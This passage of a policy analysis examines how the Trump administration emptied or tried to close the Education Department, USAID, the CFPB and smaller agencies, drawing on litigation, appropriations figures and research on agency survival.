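These details come from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the Supreme Court's *McMahon v. New York* (2025). Many of the department's beneficiaries tried to defend it. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued, followed by a group of school districts and unions. On May 22 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the layoffs, the closure order and the transfer of programs to other agencies, and told the department to reinstate the staff. An appeals court left the order in place.

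On July 14 the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order, without explanation, while the appeal continued. The government had argued that the harms the plaintiffs feared were too speculative, that disputes about federal employment belonged before specialised boards, and that the judge had no power to order reinstatement. Sotomayor, joined by two other justices, wrote in dissent that the decision let the administration "repeal statutes by firing all those necessary to carry them out."

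The Supreme Court did not rule that the layoffs were legal. In February 2026, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE’s Final Failure*, the Massachusetts judge was still gathering evidence on whether they were ordinary layoffs or a disguised attempt to abolish the department. But a temporary order can have lasting effects, because laid-off employees find other work and the department loses their expertise.

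Counts of how many employees the department lost differ. The department's inspector general, in *Review of U.S. Department of Education Changes in Staffing and Operations* (2026), found that at least 1,579 of 3,902 employees had left, or 40%. Brookings, a think tank, put the net loss for 2025 at about 1,700 people, almost half of the workforce.

The administration tried to lay off another 465 people, about a fifth of the remaining staff, during a government shutdown in October 2025 (Lieberman and Schultz, 2025, *Ed. Dept. Offices Will Be Virtually Wiped Out in Latest Layoffs*). A judge halted the layoffs within a week, and the law that ended the shutdown cancelled them and banned more until the end of January. This is weak evidence for the power of education groups, because the law protected staff across the government. A civil rights lawyer told House Democrats that many of the people who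 returned did not get their old jobs back.

### Moving the programs by agreement

The administration also began moving the department's work elsewhere, through agreements signed in 2025 and 2026 for other departments to run its programs. The largest had the Department of Labor manage about $28 billion in school grants, including Title I, according to K-12 Dive, a news site about schools. In June 2026 the administration announced that the Department of Health and Human Services would run special education programs and the Justice Department would enforce civil rights in schools. Ten agreements were already in place, according to *Trump administration further guts U.S. Education Department* (Miranda, 2026).

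The main legal basis for the department's interagency agreements is the Economy Act, which lets one agency pay another for services. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Education Interagency Agreements* (2026) identifies two main legal questions about this arrangement.

One question is whether the department is buying services from other agencies, which the Economy Act allows, or giving away responsibilities that Congress assigned to it, which the Act does not allow. Under the agreements, the Labor Department monitors grant recipients and oversees their withdrawals of money, while the Education Department keeps control of budget requests, policy and final decisions. That division may be legal as written, but whether it is legal in practice depends on what the other agencies actually do.

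The other question is whether the payments violate a clause in the annual funding law that bars the department from transferring money to another agency unless an appropriations law allows it. The Economy Act is not an appropriations law, so the clause seems to forbid them. The counterargument is that Congress meant only to stop agencies from changing how much they spend on each purpose, and money for Title I grants still goes to Title I grants if the Labor Department manages them. Congress has used similar wording in more than 40 laws since 2002, but the researchers found no court decision that interprets it.

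Some people who want a smaller government also criticize the agreements. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complains that they move programs between federal agencies without ending any or returning them to the states. The agreements are also easier for a later administration to reverse than a law would be. In July 2026 a House committee approved ten bills to make many of the transfers permanent, but Republicans held only 53 Senate seats (Miranda, 2026, *Next step toward dismantling Dept. of Education begins*). In October, McMahon was still trying to close the department.

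### What Congress paid for

Beneficiaries defended the department's money much more successfully. The department normally releases part of its school grants each July 1 so that states can prepare for the new school year. In 2025 it held back about $6.8 billion for teacher training, after-school clubs, English learners and other programs. States sued, school districts complained, and ten Republican senators asked the White House to release the money. By July 25, less than two weeks after the Supreme Court had let the staff cuts go ahead, the administration had agreed to release all of it.

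Congress then rejected most of the cuts Trump proposed for 2026. The figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026).

| Item | 2025 funding | Trump's request for 2026 | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title I grants | $18.4 billion | $18.4 billion | $18.4 billion |
| Special education | $15.5 billion | $15.5 billion | $15.5 billion |
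| Grants for English learners | $890 million | $0 | $890 million |
| Education research and statistics | $793 million | $261 million | $790 million |
| Civil rights office | $140 million | About $91 million | $140 million |
| Department salaries and expenses | About $420 million | About $290 million | $400 million |
| All discretionary funding | $78.8 billion | $66.7 billion | $79.0 billion |

Trump did not ask for cuts to Title I or special education, even while trying to close the department that runs them. These programs reach schools across the country, and their supporters may have deterred him from requesting cuts that Congress would probably have refused. He did propose lowering the maximum Pell Grant by almost $1,700, but Congress kept it at $7,395. Congress also did not enact a House committee's proposal to cut Title I by a quarter.

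Congress gave the department itself much weaker protection. It cut the salaries account by about $21 million. *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority, presents lower staffing budgets "across the board" as an achievement. The law requires the department to support enough staff to carry out its legal duties but does not specify a number.

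Congress also left the transfer agreements in place. An official statement accompanying the law said the department had no authority to hand its basic responsibilities to other agencies, but the statement is not binding. Julia Martin, who works for a group that advises on education law, told K-12 Dive that opponents of the agreements "lost that negotiation." The law also restricts spending on relocating offices or reorganising programs. The department said these limits did not prevent it from working with other agencies, and it continued the transfers (Federal News Network, *Congress fully funded Education Dept, but it’s moving ahead with reassigning employees*, 2026).

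The next budget could follow the same pattern. The House committee's bill for 2027 would cut the department's funding by $8 billion, to $70.7 billion, according to AccessLex's *Higher Ed Policy Roundup*. In November 2026, a Senate committee proposed a 19% increase (Arundel, 2026, *Senate committee's FY27 plan gives Education Department 19% boost*).

### Why the money was safer than the organisation

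When a grant doesn't arrive, a school is short of money at once and knows whom to blame. The harm from the department losing staff tends to appear later and in fewer places. Sotomayor's dissent describes a technical college in Washington State that needed federal approval before one of its campuses could admit students with federal aid. Approvals used to take less than seven weeks, but this one took more than eighteen, and the campus enrolled less than a fifth of the students it had expected. The delay badly hurt the college, but few people elsewhere would have heard about it.

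Congress can also set a department's funding more easily than it can make a hostile secretary run the department well. It can write $18.4 billion into a law, but it can't easily guarantee that experienced staff will be there to answer a school's questions.

Some beneficiaries did care about the organisation. In July 2025 about a dozen former special education officials from administrations of both parties asked Congress to keep special education in the department, because they worried that scattering programs would weaken the rights of disabled students. The administration announced the transfer a year later anyway. So the department lost its work partly because beneficiaries were indifferent and partly because its defenders had no effective way to stop the transfers.

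The transfers could also weaken future support for the department, because schools will have less reason to care whether it exists if their grants keep arriving reliably. By January 2026 the Labor Department's system had handled about $575 million in payments for career and adult education. Democratic senators said the change had delayed money and raised costs, while the administration said it was working well.

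### AmeriCorps and other small agencies

The administration also tried to close several much smaller bodies that give out grants. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, did much of this work. The table compares four of these bodies, based on accounts by Wake Up To Politics and the Congressional Research Service.

| Body | What the administration did in 2025 | What judges did | What Congress did for 2026 |
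|---|---|---|---|
| AmeriCorps, which supports community service | Put almost all staff on leave and ordered an end to nearly half the grants | Restored staff and grants | Provided $1.3 billion |
| National Endowment for the Humanities | Sought staff cuts of up to 80% and cancelled grants | Restored grants | Refused to end its funding |
| Institute of Museum and Library Services | Put all staff on leave | Restored grants | Provided $292 million |
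| Corporation for Public Broadcasting | Asked Congress to cancel its money | Not the deciding factor | Cancelled $1.1 billion and provided nothing new |

AmeriCorps received 22% more than in 2025, but its main programs only returned to their 2024 funding levels. The library institute lost just 1%. Grants were easier to restore than organisations. Baehler reports in *Safeguarding the US Federal Government Workforce* that the Minority Business Development Agency, another small body, lost 51% of its staff in 2025.

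Trump asked Congress to eliminate 46 programs and agencies in the 2026 budget, and Congress refused in 44 cases. The survivors included the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and doesn't fund any large group of people. One of the two exceptions, an office that relocated Navajo and Hopi families, had nearly finished its work. Because Congress spared almost everything, strong beneficiaries, such as the volunteers, libraries and scholars who defended some agencies, can't be the whole explanation. The budget also needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans had to reach a deal with Democrats.

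The other exception was public broadcasting, which had listeners and viewers in every state. Congress cancelled its funding through a rescission, a special procedure for taking back funds that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Many Republicans also thought public broadcasters were biased against them, so pressure from the audience did not persuade enough of them. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting announced in January 2026 that it would dissolve.

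The administration could have asked Congress to take back education grants in the same way, but it left them out of the 2025 package. Besides cutting funds for public broadcasting, the package cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid, most of whose beneficiaries cannot vote in American elections.

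## USAID: an agency emptied while its statute stands

Most of the foreign aid money Congress cancelled in 2025 would have gone through the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which led the country's humanitarian and development work abroad. By the time Congress voted, the Trump administration had ended most of the agency's programs and sent layoff notices to nearly all its staff. Congress has never abolished USAID, and the law that establishes it is still in force.

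### What protected it on paper

USAID began in 1961 under an executive order from President Kennedy, so at first a later president could have undone it. In 1998 a Republican Congress gave it a statute. 22 U.S.C. 6563 provides that "there is within the Executive branch of Government" a US Agency for International Development, unless the president abolishes it through a one-off reorganization plan. President Clinton kept the agency, and the power to submit a plan expired in 1999. In February 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *USAID Under the Trump Administration* concluded that abolishing, moving or merging USAID would require an act of Congress.

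The statute had gaps, though. It placed USAID's administrator under the direct authority of the Secretary of State, and no law fixed the agency's internal organisation. An administration could shift offices to the State Department if it first notified and consulted congressional committees. Earlier administrations had waited for the committees to respond, and Trump's first administration sent nine notifications for a single restructuring.

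USAID depended on yearly appropriations, but they were large. It managed more than $35 billion in 2024 and worked in about 130 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* (2025). Both parties had supported its work. George W. Bush launched PEPFAR, an HIV program that USAID helped run and that has received more than $120 billion since 2004. The agency also had a security rationale, since American aid goes partly to strategically important countries and countries at war, and Ukraine received the most USAID money in 2024.

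USAID's weak point was its clientele. Most of the people it helped lived abroad. Thousands of charities, companies and universities, many of them American, carried out its projects, but they relied on its payments and had few resources to fight back once the payments stopped.

### From pause to closure

On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid while officials reviewed it. By February 1, USAID's website was offline. On February 3, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced he was the agency's acting administrator, and the administration told staff to stay away from headquarters. That week it also announced it would put nearly all directly employed staff on leave.

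On February 26 the administration cancelled 5,800 USAID awards (grants and contracts) and another 4,100 at the State Department. It told a court that Rubio had "individually reviewed" the cancellations. On March 10 Rubio announced that 83% of the agency's programs were gone. Two weeks after the cancellations, Devex's *Inside USAID's postmortem program review* reported that USAID staff were reviewing awards that had already ended, to make the totals match figures Rubio had tweeted.

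The layoff notices followed on March 28, and most took effect by July 1. That day, Rubio declared that USAID would stop running foreign aid and that the State Department would take over what remained. Later in July, Congress passed the Rescissions Act of 2025, which defunded public broadcasting and cancelled $7.9 billion in foreign affairs funding.

The newsletter Wake Up To Politics argues that USAID's closure lasted, while attempts to close other agencies stalled, because Congress approved the cuts to USAID. That approval may help explain why nobody has reversed the closure, but it can't explain how the closure happened, because the staff and programs were mostly gone before Congress voted.

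USAID's worldwide workforce fell 98%, from about 13,600 in January 2025 to 241 by April (apparently April 2026), according to *State Department Lacks Data On Decision Process For USAID Programs* (2026), Legis1's account of an audit by the GAO, Congress's auditor. The audit also found that about 6,780 of 7,510 awards had ended by March 2026, which would leave about 730. But the State Department's inspector general counted 1,504 transferred programs in September 2025 (*Evaluation of Department of State Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs*, 2026). The two offices may have been counting different things, and the GAO found that the State Department's own records were incomplete.

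The Rescissions Act is still in force, but Congress provided new aid money for 2026. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2026). The 2025 column shows approximately what was left after the rescission.

| Item | 2025 | Trump's request for 2026 | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $9.5 billion | $3.8 billion | $9.4 billion |
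| Humanitarian aid | $7.4 billion | $4.0 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Other development aid | $4.3 billion | $2.9 billion | $7.0 billion |
| USAID's running costs and inspector general | $1.9 billion | $0 | $175 million |

As with the Department of Education, Congress protected the aid much better than it protected the agency. It changed the name of the part of the spending law that had carried USAID's name to "Administration of Assistance". Members of Congress had introduced bills in 2025 to abolish USAID and to save it, but the spending law did neither.

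### How to empty an agency without a new law

The administration used several methods at USAID and elsewhere, and they reinforced one another.

Administrative leave is the fastest way to empty an agency. Employees keep their pay but stop working, so it can lose most of its capacity in a day. Employees or their unions can object, but mainly through slow procedures for personnel disputes.

*Reductions in Force Challenges in the Federal Courts* (Bednar, 2025) explains that a formal layoff, or reduction in force, needs a reason, which can be a lack of funds, a lack of work or a reorganisation. An administration can create all of these itself. If it cancels an agency's projects, the people who managed them have no work left. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let agencies keep planning mass layoffs, while expressing "no view on the legality" of any particular plan.

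Congress can block layoffs by passing a clear ban. A judge found that layoffs at several departments around the autumn 2025 shutdown broke a funding law, and the administration dropped its appeal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Lawyers Drop Appeal in Legal Battle Over Shutdown Layoffs* (2026).

Officials can also push people to resign. In early 2025 more than two million federal workers received an email inviting them to leave by September 30. Baehler reports estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 accepted, many under heavy pressure and the threat of later layoffs. Someone who has agreed to resign is in a weak position to sue. Congress could restrict such offers, but it would have to act before people left.

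Cancelling contracts was especially effective against USAID because other organisations carried out most of its projects. *U.S. Foreign Assistance* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) reports that as many as 280,000 people doing contracted work lost their jobs, in addition to the agency's own staff. Contractors can seek compensation, but that doesn't restart services such as clinics.

An agency without its own leader has nobody senior to defend it. Rubio ran USAID while he also ran the State Department, which was absorbing it. By January 2026, USAID's inspector general was addressing reports to Eric Ueland, who was "performing the duties" of administrator. The Senate can reject a nominee for administrator, but it can't make the president nominate anyone.

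Impoundment takes away an agency's money. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress and can hold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the president has to release it. On August 29, 2025, the administration asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, including about $4 billion that would expire on September 30, before the 45 days were up. The administration could therefore hold that $4 billion until it expired, whether or not Congress agreed, a tactic known as a pocket rescission.

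In June 2026, *Huge grab of power* (Barry-Jester, 2026) reported that officials had largely refused to follow Congress's instructions on aid spending. The administration also planned to spend $19.2 billion of USAID funds on closing the agency. *Congressional Opposition to Close Out Use of 19.2 Billion USAID Funds* (Miolene, 2026) reported that seventeen Democratic senators called this an illegal impoundment. High closing costs did not protect USAID as Carpenter and Lewis would predict, perhaps because the administration closed the agency before working out how to pay for the closure.

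Reclassifying civil servants makes them easier to fire. Trump's executive order created the Schedule Policy/Career category for those whose work affects policy. People in it lose the usual procedural protections against dismissal, and under the order they can be fired for failing to implement the administration's policies faithfully. The government's personnel office initially expected to move about 50,000 positions into the category. A later president could revoke the order, and Congress could put the old protections into law.

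### Why the courts acted late

Unions, charities and contractors began suing within weeks. Most early rulings were based on who could sue and in which court, and left open whether a president can dismantle an agency that Congress has established.

*The D.C. Circuit Has Quietly Set the Rules for Dismantling Government* (Anderson, 2025) describes the government's main argument, which was that employees had to take their complaints to civil service bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board. Organisations that had lost funding, the government argued, had to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government under the Tucker Act. Neither route makes it easy to get an order that stops the government while a case continues. Under this argument, the closure of an agency also becomes thousands of separate disputes about jobs and contracts, none of which is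 about the closure itself.

In May 2025 the full federal appeals court in Washington partly rejected this argument in cases about Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Most of its judges seemed to accept, for the time being, that ordinary courts usually can't hear complaints about dismissals. But they allowed that a judge might step in if staff cuts kept an agency from carrying out its legal duties. They also doubted that the Tucker Act covered claims that withholding money violated a statute or the Constitution.

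USAID's unions had less success. Judge Carl Nichols first blocked the plan to put staff on leave, then let it go ahead in February 2025. In July, he dismissed the case two unions and the charity Oxfam had brought against the closure, for lack of jurisdiction. According to Devex's *Judge dismisses lawsuits challenging Trump’s USAID dismantling*, he described the employee groups' complaints as "quintessentially personnel-related injuries". At a hearing in April 2026, seven months or more after the layoffs, at least two appeal judges appeared to question this ruling (Foretek 2026, *Judges Call Ruling On USAID Shutdown Standing Unusual*).

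The plaintiffs in another lawsuit argued that Elon Musk had exercised power over USAID that should belong to officials confirmed by the Senate. A judge agreed and barred Musk's team from making further cuts. An appeals court lifted the ban on March 28, 2025, because government officials had approved the cuts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The case continued, and in February 2026 the judge ruled that lawyers could question Musk under oath.

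In court, aid groups did best when they asked for money they had already earned. The Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to let an order in their favour stand, and the government later said it had paid nearly all of $2 billion in invoices for completed work. Aid groups did worse with claims about future spending. In August 2025 an appeals panel ruled 2 to 1 that only the head of the GAO, not aid groups, could challenge the withholding of funds, according to KBAR's *Appeals court ruling will let Trump administration cut billions in foreign aid*.

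The groups pursued other claims, and in early September Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to spend $11.5 billion before the funds expired. Ali wrote that officials could choose the recipients but "do not have any discretion as to whether to spend the funds", according to Global Health Council's *Judge Orders Trump Administration to Release Billions in Foreign Aid*. The government said it would spend most of the money and asked the Supreme Court to let it withhold the remaining $4 billion. The Court agreed on September 26, with three justices dissenting. The Court's order was temporary, but the money was due to expire four days later.

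Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid* reports that a judge in Washington dismissed three claims against the mass cancellation of aid awards and let 15 others proceed. Even if the plaintiffs win, a court can't easily bring back charities that have closed.

### The arguments for and against

The administration argues that USAID had stopped serving American interests. Officials cited projects such as $1.5 million for diversity programs in Serbian workplaces and, in a State Department memo, complained of "decades of institutional drift". Rubio argued that the State Department would run aid with more accountability and in line with the president's foreign policy. The administration's supporters also make the constitutional argument that voters elect the president to direct foreign policy, and they point out that the 1998 law already placed USAID under the secretary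 of state.

Some of the criticism of USAID's management was justified. The GAO found that neither USAID nor the State Department required training to spot fraud, and that both had weaknesses in how they vetted the organisations they funded. The State Department had the same problems, so moving aid there would not by itself fix them. The GAO's September 2026 audit found that the department also lacked written standards for deciding which programs fit its priorities. The department's inspector general reported problems with staffing, training and access to computer systems.

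Critics say the administration ignored Congress's decisions to have a separate aid agency and to fund its work. On March 28, after it had already cancelled most USAID programs, the administration formally notified Congress of its plan to cut them and move the rest.

Critics also point to the harm abroad. American cuts to the World Food Programme in Yemen ended food aid for 2.4 million people. A Boston University epidemiologist used a model to estimate that US aid cuts have caused more than 800,000 deaths. That figure depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the cuts, but there were also reports of medicine shortages and rising deaths from malnutrition in several countries.

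### Who left the government

USAID was an extreme case in a wider reduction. Baehler, using official personnel data, reports that 322,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and 102,000 joined, a net loss of about 10% of 2.3 million civilian employees. About 24,000 departures, or 7%, were involuntary, so rules against unlawful dismissal could directly protect only a small share of those who left. Many of the others would have retired or changed jobs anyway, and the totals don't show how many left under pressure.

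Staff losses were very uneven across agencies. USAID's workforce fell by 92% over the year, while the Department of Veterans Affairs lost 6% and the Department of Homeland Security 1%. Immigration and Customs Enforcement reportedly grew by 120%.

In early 2025, Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford University, compared the first reported layoffs with an earlier survey in which federal executives rated how liberal or conservative each agency was. The layoffs fell mostly on agencies that the executives considered liberal. Bonica took this as evidence that the administration was targeting agencies for their ideology rather than mainly trying to save money.

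The correlation is informative, but it does not show motive. Agencies with liberal reputations are more likely to regulate businesses or run social programs, while agencies with conservative reputations are more likely to work on defence or law enforcement. An administration that wanted more border enforcement and less foreign aid would produce much the same pattern even if it did not consider their reputations. The survey was also about a decade old, and the analysis came too early to include most of the year's resignations.

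Still, a reputation score is probably a better guide to hostility than the party measure in the survival studies. That measure would class Trump as friendly to the Environmental Protection Agency because Richard Nixon, also a Republican, created it.

### Would the survival studies notice?

USAID still has its statute, an acting head and some staff. By this report's definitions it is hollowed out rather than terminated, though only narrowly. If its last employees left and nobody replaced them, it would be in the same position as the Office of Technology Assessment. A study that looked only for formal endings could record USAID as having survived 2025.

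Leaving out cases like this could make statutes look more protective than they are. Suppose presidents set out to destroy ten agencies with statutes and ten without. They abolish all ten without statutes, but abolish only five of those with statutes and empty the other five. If we counted only formal abolitions, a statute would appear to halve the risk, which is about what Lewis found, yet all twenty agencies would have stopped working.

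There is no evidence that agencies were emptied on a large scale while their statutes stood between 1946 and 1997, the years Lewis studied, but the data could not have revealed it. USAID shows that a president can now empty a large agency within months. Future studies could track staff and spending each year and record when an agency loses, say, 90% of either. Any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, but under this one the Department of Education would still count as surviving after losing nearly half its staff.

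USAID's statute may still matter later, because a president who wanted the agency back could appoint an administrator and rebuild it as soon as Congress provided the money. Democrats were trying to revive foreign aid in late 2026. On December 3, Bouscaren (2026) reported in *The USAID website went dark in 2025. Now it's back* that the administration had put the agency's website back online with internal emails that it hoped would help fend off those efforts.

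Rebuilding would be slow even with the law in place. Mike Benz, who helped the administration investigate USAID, told Just the News in October that a career there would now be "inherently less attractive", because recruits would know that another president could shut the agency down four years later.

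## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: what an independent budget protects

USAID needed money from Congress every year and answered to the secretary of state. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, has its own source of money, and the law once protected its director against dismissal. In February 2025, the second Trump administration set out to shrink both agencies. By the following spring, USAID had a few hundred employees left, and the bureau had 1,174.

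### Built to outlast its founders

Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The bureau took over many consumer protection powers that seven agencies had shared, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Democrats held the presidency and both houses, and hardly any Republicans voted for the act. Four months after it passed, the Democrats lost the House. They had insulated the bureau, as Moe's theory predicts a coalition in this position will do.

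Congress gave the bureau a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It also let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which funds itself from its own income. The Dodd-Frank Act bars the appropriations committees from reviewing these funds.

Republicans objected to these two features. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would block any nominee for director until Congress replaced the director with a board and put the bureau on yearly appropriations. They got neither change, and the Senate confirmed a director in 2013.

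### The funding formula

Each quarter the director decides how much money the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve transfers that amount from its "combined earnings". Over a year, the transfers cannot exceed a cap:

cap = percentage × $4.98 billion × adjustment for labor costs

The bureau's funding cap is a percentage of the $4.98 billion the Federal Reserve spent on its own operations in 2009, adjusted for labor costs. The percentage started at 10 and reached 12 in 2013. By 2025 the labor cost adjustment had grown to about 1.377, so the cap was 0.12 × $4.98 billion × 1.377, or $823 million. The bureau can keep unspent money as a reserve.

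The bureau can keep drawing funds during a government shutdown. But the director has to request them, so the independent budget works as intended only if the director wants the bureau to have the money. The bureau's founders had tried to ensure this by protecting the director from removal, but the Supreme Court had already struck down that protection.

### How the removal protection fell

In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), a law firm that had refused to hand over documents to the bureau argued that its structure was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court agreed, ruling 5 to 4 that Congress could not limit the president's power to fire a single director who held so much executive power. The majority counted the independent budget against the bureau because it gave the president one less way to influence a director he could not fire at will. The justices struck down the removal protection but left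 the rest of the statute in place, so the bureau continued to operate.

The ruling first helped a Democrat, Joe Biden, who asked the bureau's Republican director to resign on his first day in office, and she did. Four years later Trump fired Biden's appointee, Rohit Chopra, whose term would have run until October 2026. If the director had still had the original protection from removal, the bureau might have spent most of the first two years of Trump's second term under someone who supported its work.

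*Seila Law* left open whether Congress could still protect members of commissions from being fired at will. A 1935 case, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Trump fired the commission's two Democrats in March 2025, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues in federal court, and that the Constitution gives executive power to the president.

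On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. According to *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, five justices kept Cook in office while her case continued. They held that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the first national banks, which Congress kept free of full presidential control so that politicians could not manipulate monetary policy. The exception doesn't help the bureau, even though the bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve System.

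| Officials | Can the president fire them at will? |
|---|---|
| CFPB director | Yes, since *Seila Law* (2020) |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency director | Yes, since *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) |
| Federal Trade Commission members | Yes, since *Slaughter* (2026) |
| Members of most other regulatory commissions, such as the National Labor Relations Board | Probably, by the reasoning in *Slaughter* |
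| Federal Reserve governors | No, under *Trump v. Cook* (2026) |
| Judges of the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims | The Court left this open |

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also fired Democratic members of other bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination. The ruling also weakens party-balance rules, which typically limit how many seats one party can hold but don't require a president to fill the others.

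Some insulation is still possible. The majority wrote that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work, and suggested that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may fall outside the rule. If an office only studied technology for Congress, as the Office of Technology Assessment did, its independence would therefore be more legally secure than a regulator's.

The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or the agreement of at least one member from the minority party, before a commission can act. These rules would make a commission harder to use for new purposes but also easier to paralyse. When Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board was left with too few members to decide cases.

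### The case for presidential control

Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion in *Slaughter* based the case for presidential control on accountability. Voters choose one president, and if the officials who enforce the law answer to that president, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." If a commissioner whom the president can't remove makes a bad decision, the president and the commissioner can blame each other. Roberts added that the framers of the Constitution had considered an executive council and rejected it for this reason.

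Roberts also argued that independent agencies are still political, because an agency that doesn't have to listen to the president tends to listen to Congress instead, especially to the members who oversee it. Lewis starts from the same observation but thinks insulated agencies last because of their closeness to Congress, which Roberts treats as a usurpation.

The bureau was also open to criticism because its director could, in principle, ignore the president for five years and the appropriations committees indefinitely, while writing rules for much of the financial industry. Most commissions at least need money from Congress every year.

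Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became the bureau's acting director in February 2025. In July 2026 he told Congress that he had found the agency "weaponized" and called for changes to its structure (Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026)). Under Vought, the bureau described most of the lawsuits it inherited as overreach. On this view, a president who campaigned on lighter regulation should be able to deliver it.

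Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. This is hard for the majority to answer, because if accountability requires the president to control everyone who exercises executive power, it is not obvious why the Federal Reserve, which also regulates banks, should be exempt. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, raised the separate concern that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them.

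The accountability argument gives a president good grounds for choosing the bureau's director and changing its priorities, but it doesn't show that he may do what the administration attempted and shut down an agency that Congress has told him to run.

### Three attacks on the money

The first attack on the bureau's funding came from the industry it regulates. The Constitution bars money from leaving the Treasury without an appropriation, and in 2022 a federal appeals court agreed with a group of payday lenders that the bureau's funding broke this rule. The Supreme Court reversed in May 2024, 7 to 2. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to be a law that names a source of public money and a purpose for it, so it doesn't have to be annual.

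The second attack came from Congress, where Republicans put a cut to the cap into the 2025 budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Senate Republicans first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that this broke the rules for such bills, so they settled on lowering it from 12% to 6.5%. That reduced the 2025 cap from $823 million to about $446 million. Because the bureau's budget was independent, its opponents had to pass a law to cut it, but they needed only 50 senators and the vice president to do so, while abolishing the bureau would have taken 60 senators.

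Under the new cap, the bureau would have almost nothing left for rent, software or travel if it kept its 2025 workforce. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the inspector general for both the Federal Reserve and the bureau, found that the bureau spent $549.6 million in the 13 months to January 2026. Pay and benefits made up $483.9 million of that, or about $447 million a year.

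The third attack came from the bureau's own leadership. In January 2018, during Trump's first term, acting director Mick Mulvaney asked the Federal Reserve for $0 for the next quarter and ran the bureau on its reserve. Vought made the same request in February 2025, calling the bureau's $711.6 million balance excessive. A court order then barred the bureau from giving up its reserve while a lawsuit over the cuts continued, according to Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*.

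By November 2025 the bureau's reserve was running out, and the administration had begun to argue that the bureau could not legally ask the Federal Reserve for more money. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the "combined earnings" from which the bureau is funded meant profits, and the Federal Reserve had none. It had been losing money since September 2022, because rising interest rates had made its payments to banks larger than its income from bonds. In 2023 it received about $164 billion in interest on its securities but had interest costs of about $281 billion. The bureau's defenders said that earnings meant income before costs, which the Federal Reserve still had.

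Three federal judges have rejected the administration's position:

- Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled in Washington on December 30, 2025, that the bureau had to keep asking for money. She noted that the transfers had continued "seamlessly" through the years of losses, as Banking Dive reported, and called the new reading a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, according to Fortune (2025). Vought disagreed with her but did not appeal, and in January he requested $145 million.
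- Judge Edward Davila ruled in California in March 2026 that the bureau's director has no authority to define the Federal Reserve's earnings at all. He also pointed out that the administration's reading would cut off the bureau's money during economic upheavals, when consumers need it most (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026)).
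- A judge in Oregon ruled in September 2026 that the attempt to halt funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, as Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, reported. Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* describes the policy as suspended, and says it almost shut the bureau.

The Federal Reserve has since returned to profit, so the dispute matters less for now. It could matter again the next time the Fed runs losses, if a higher court accepts the administration's reading.

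These rulings give the bureau only limited protection. Davila ordered the bureau to request the amount "determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary", so a director must request funding but can still decide that a much smaller bureau needs much less. The Federal Reserve can't add to a request it considers too low.

An independent budget protected the bureau well against Congress's power to withhold funding each year. House Republicans had tried for more than a decade to put the bureau on annual appropriations, and failed. The independent budget gave much weaker protection against a hostile director, and after *Seila Law* a hostile president could install one at any time. With a fixed, automatic transfer, the director would no longer have to request the money but would still decide how to spend it.

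### The attempts to dismiss the staff

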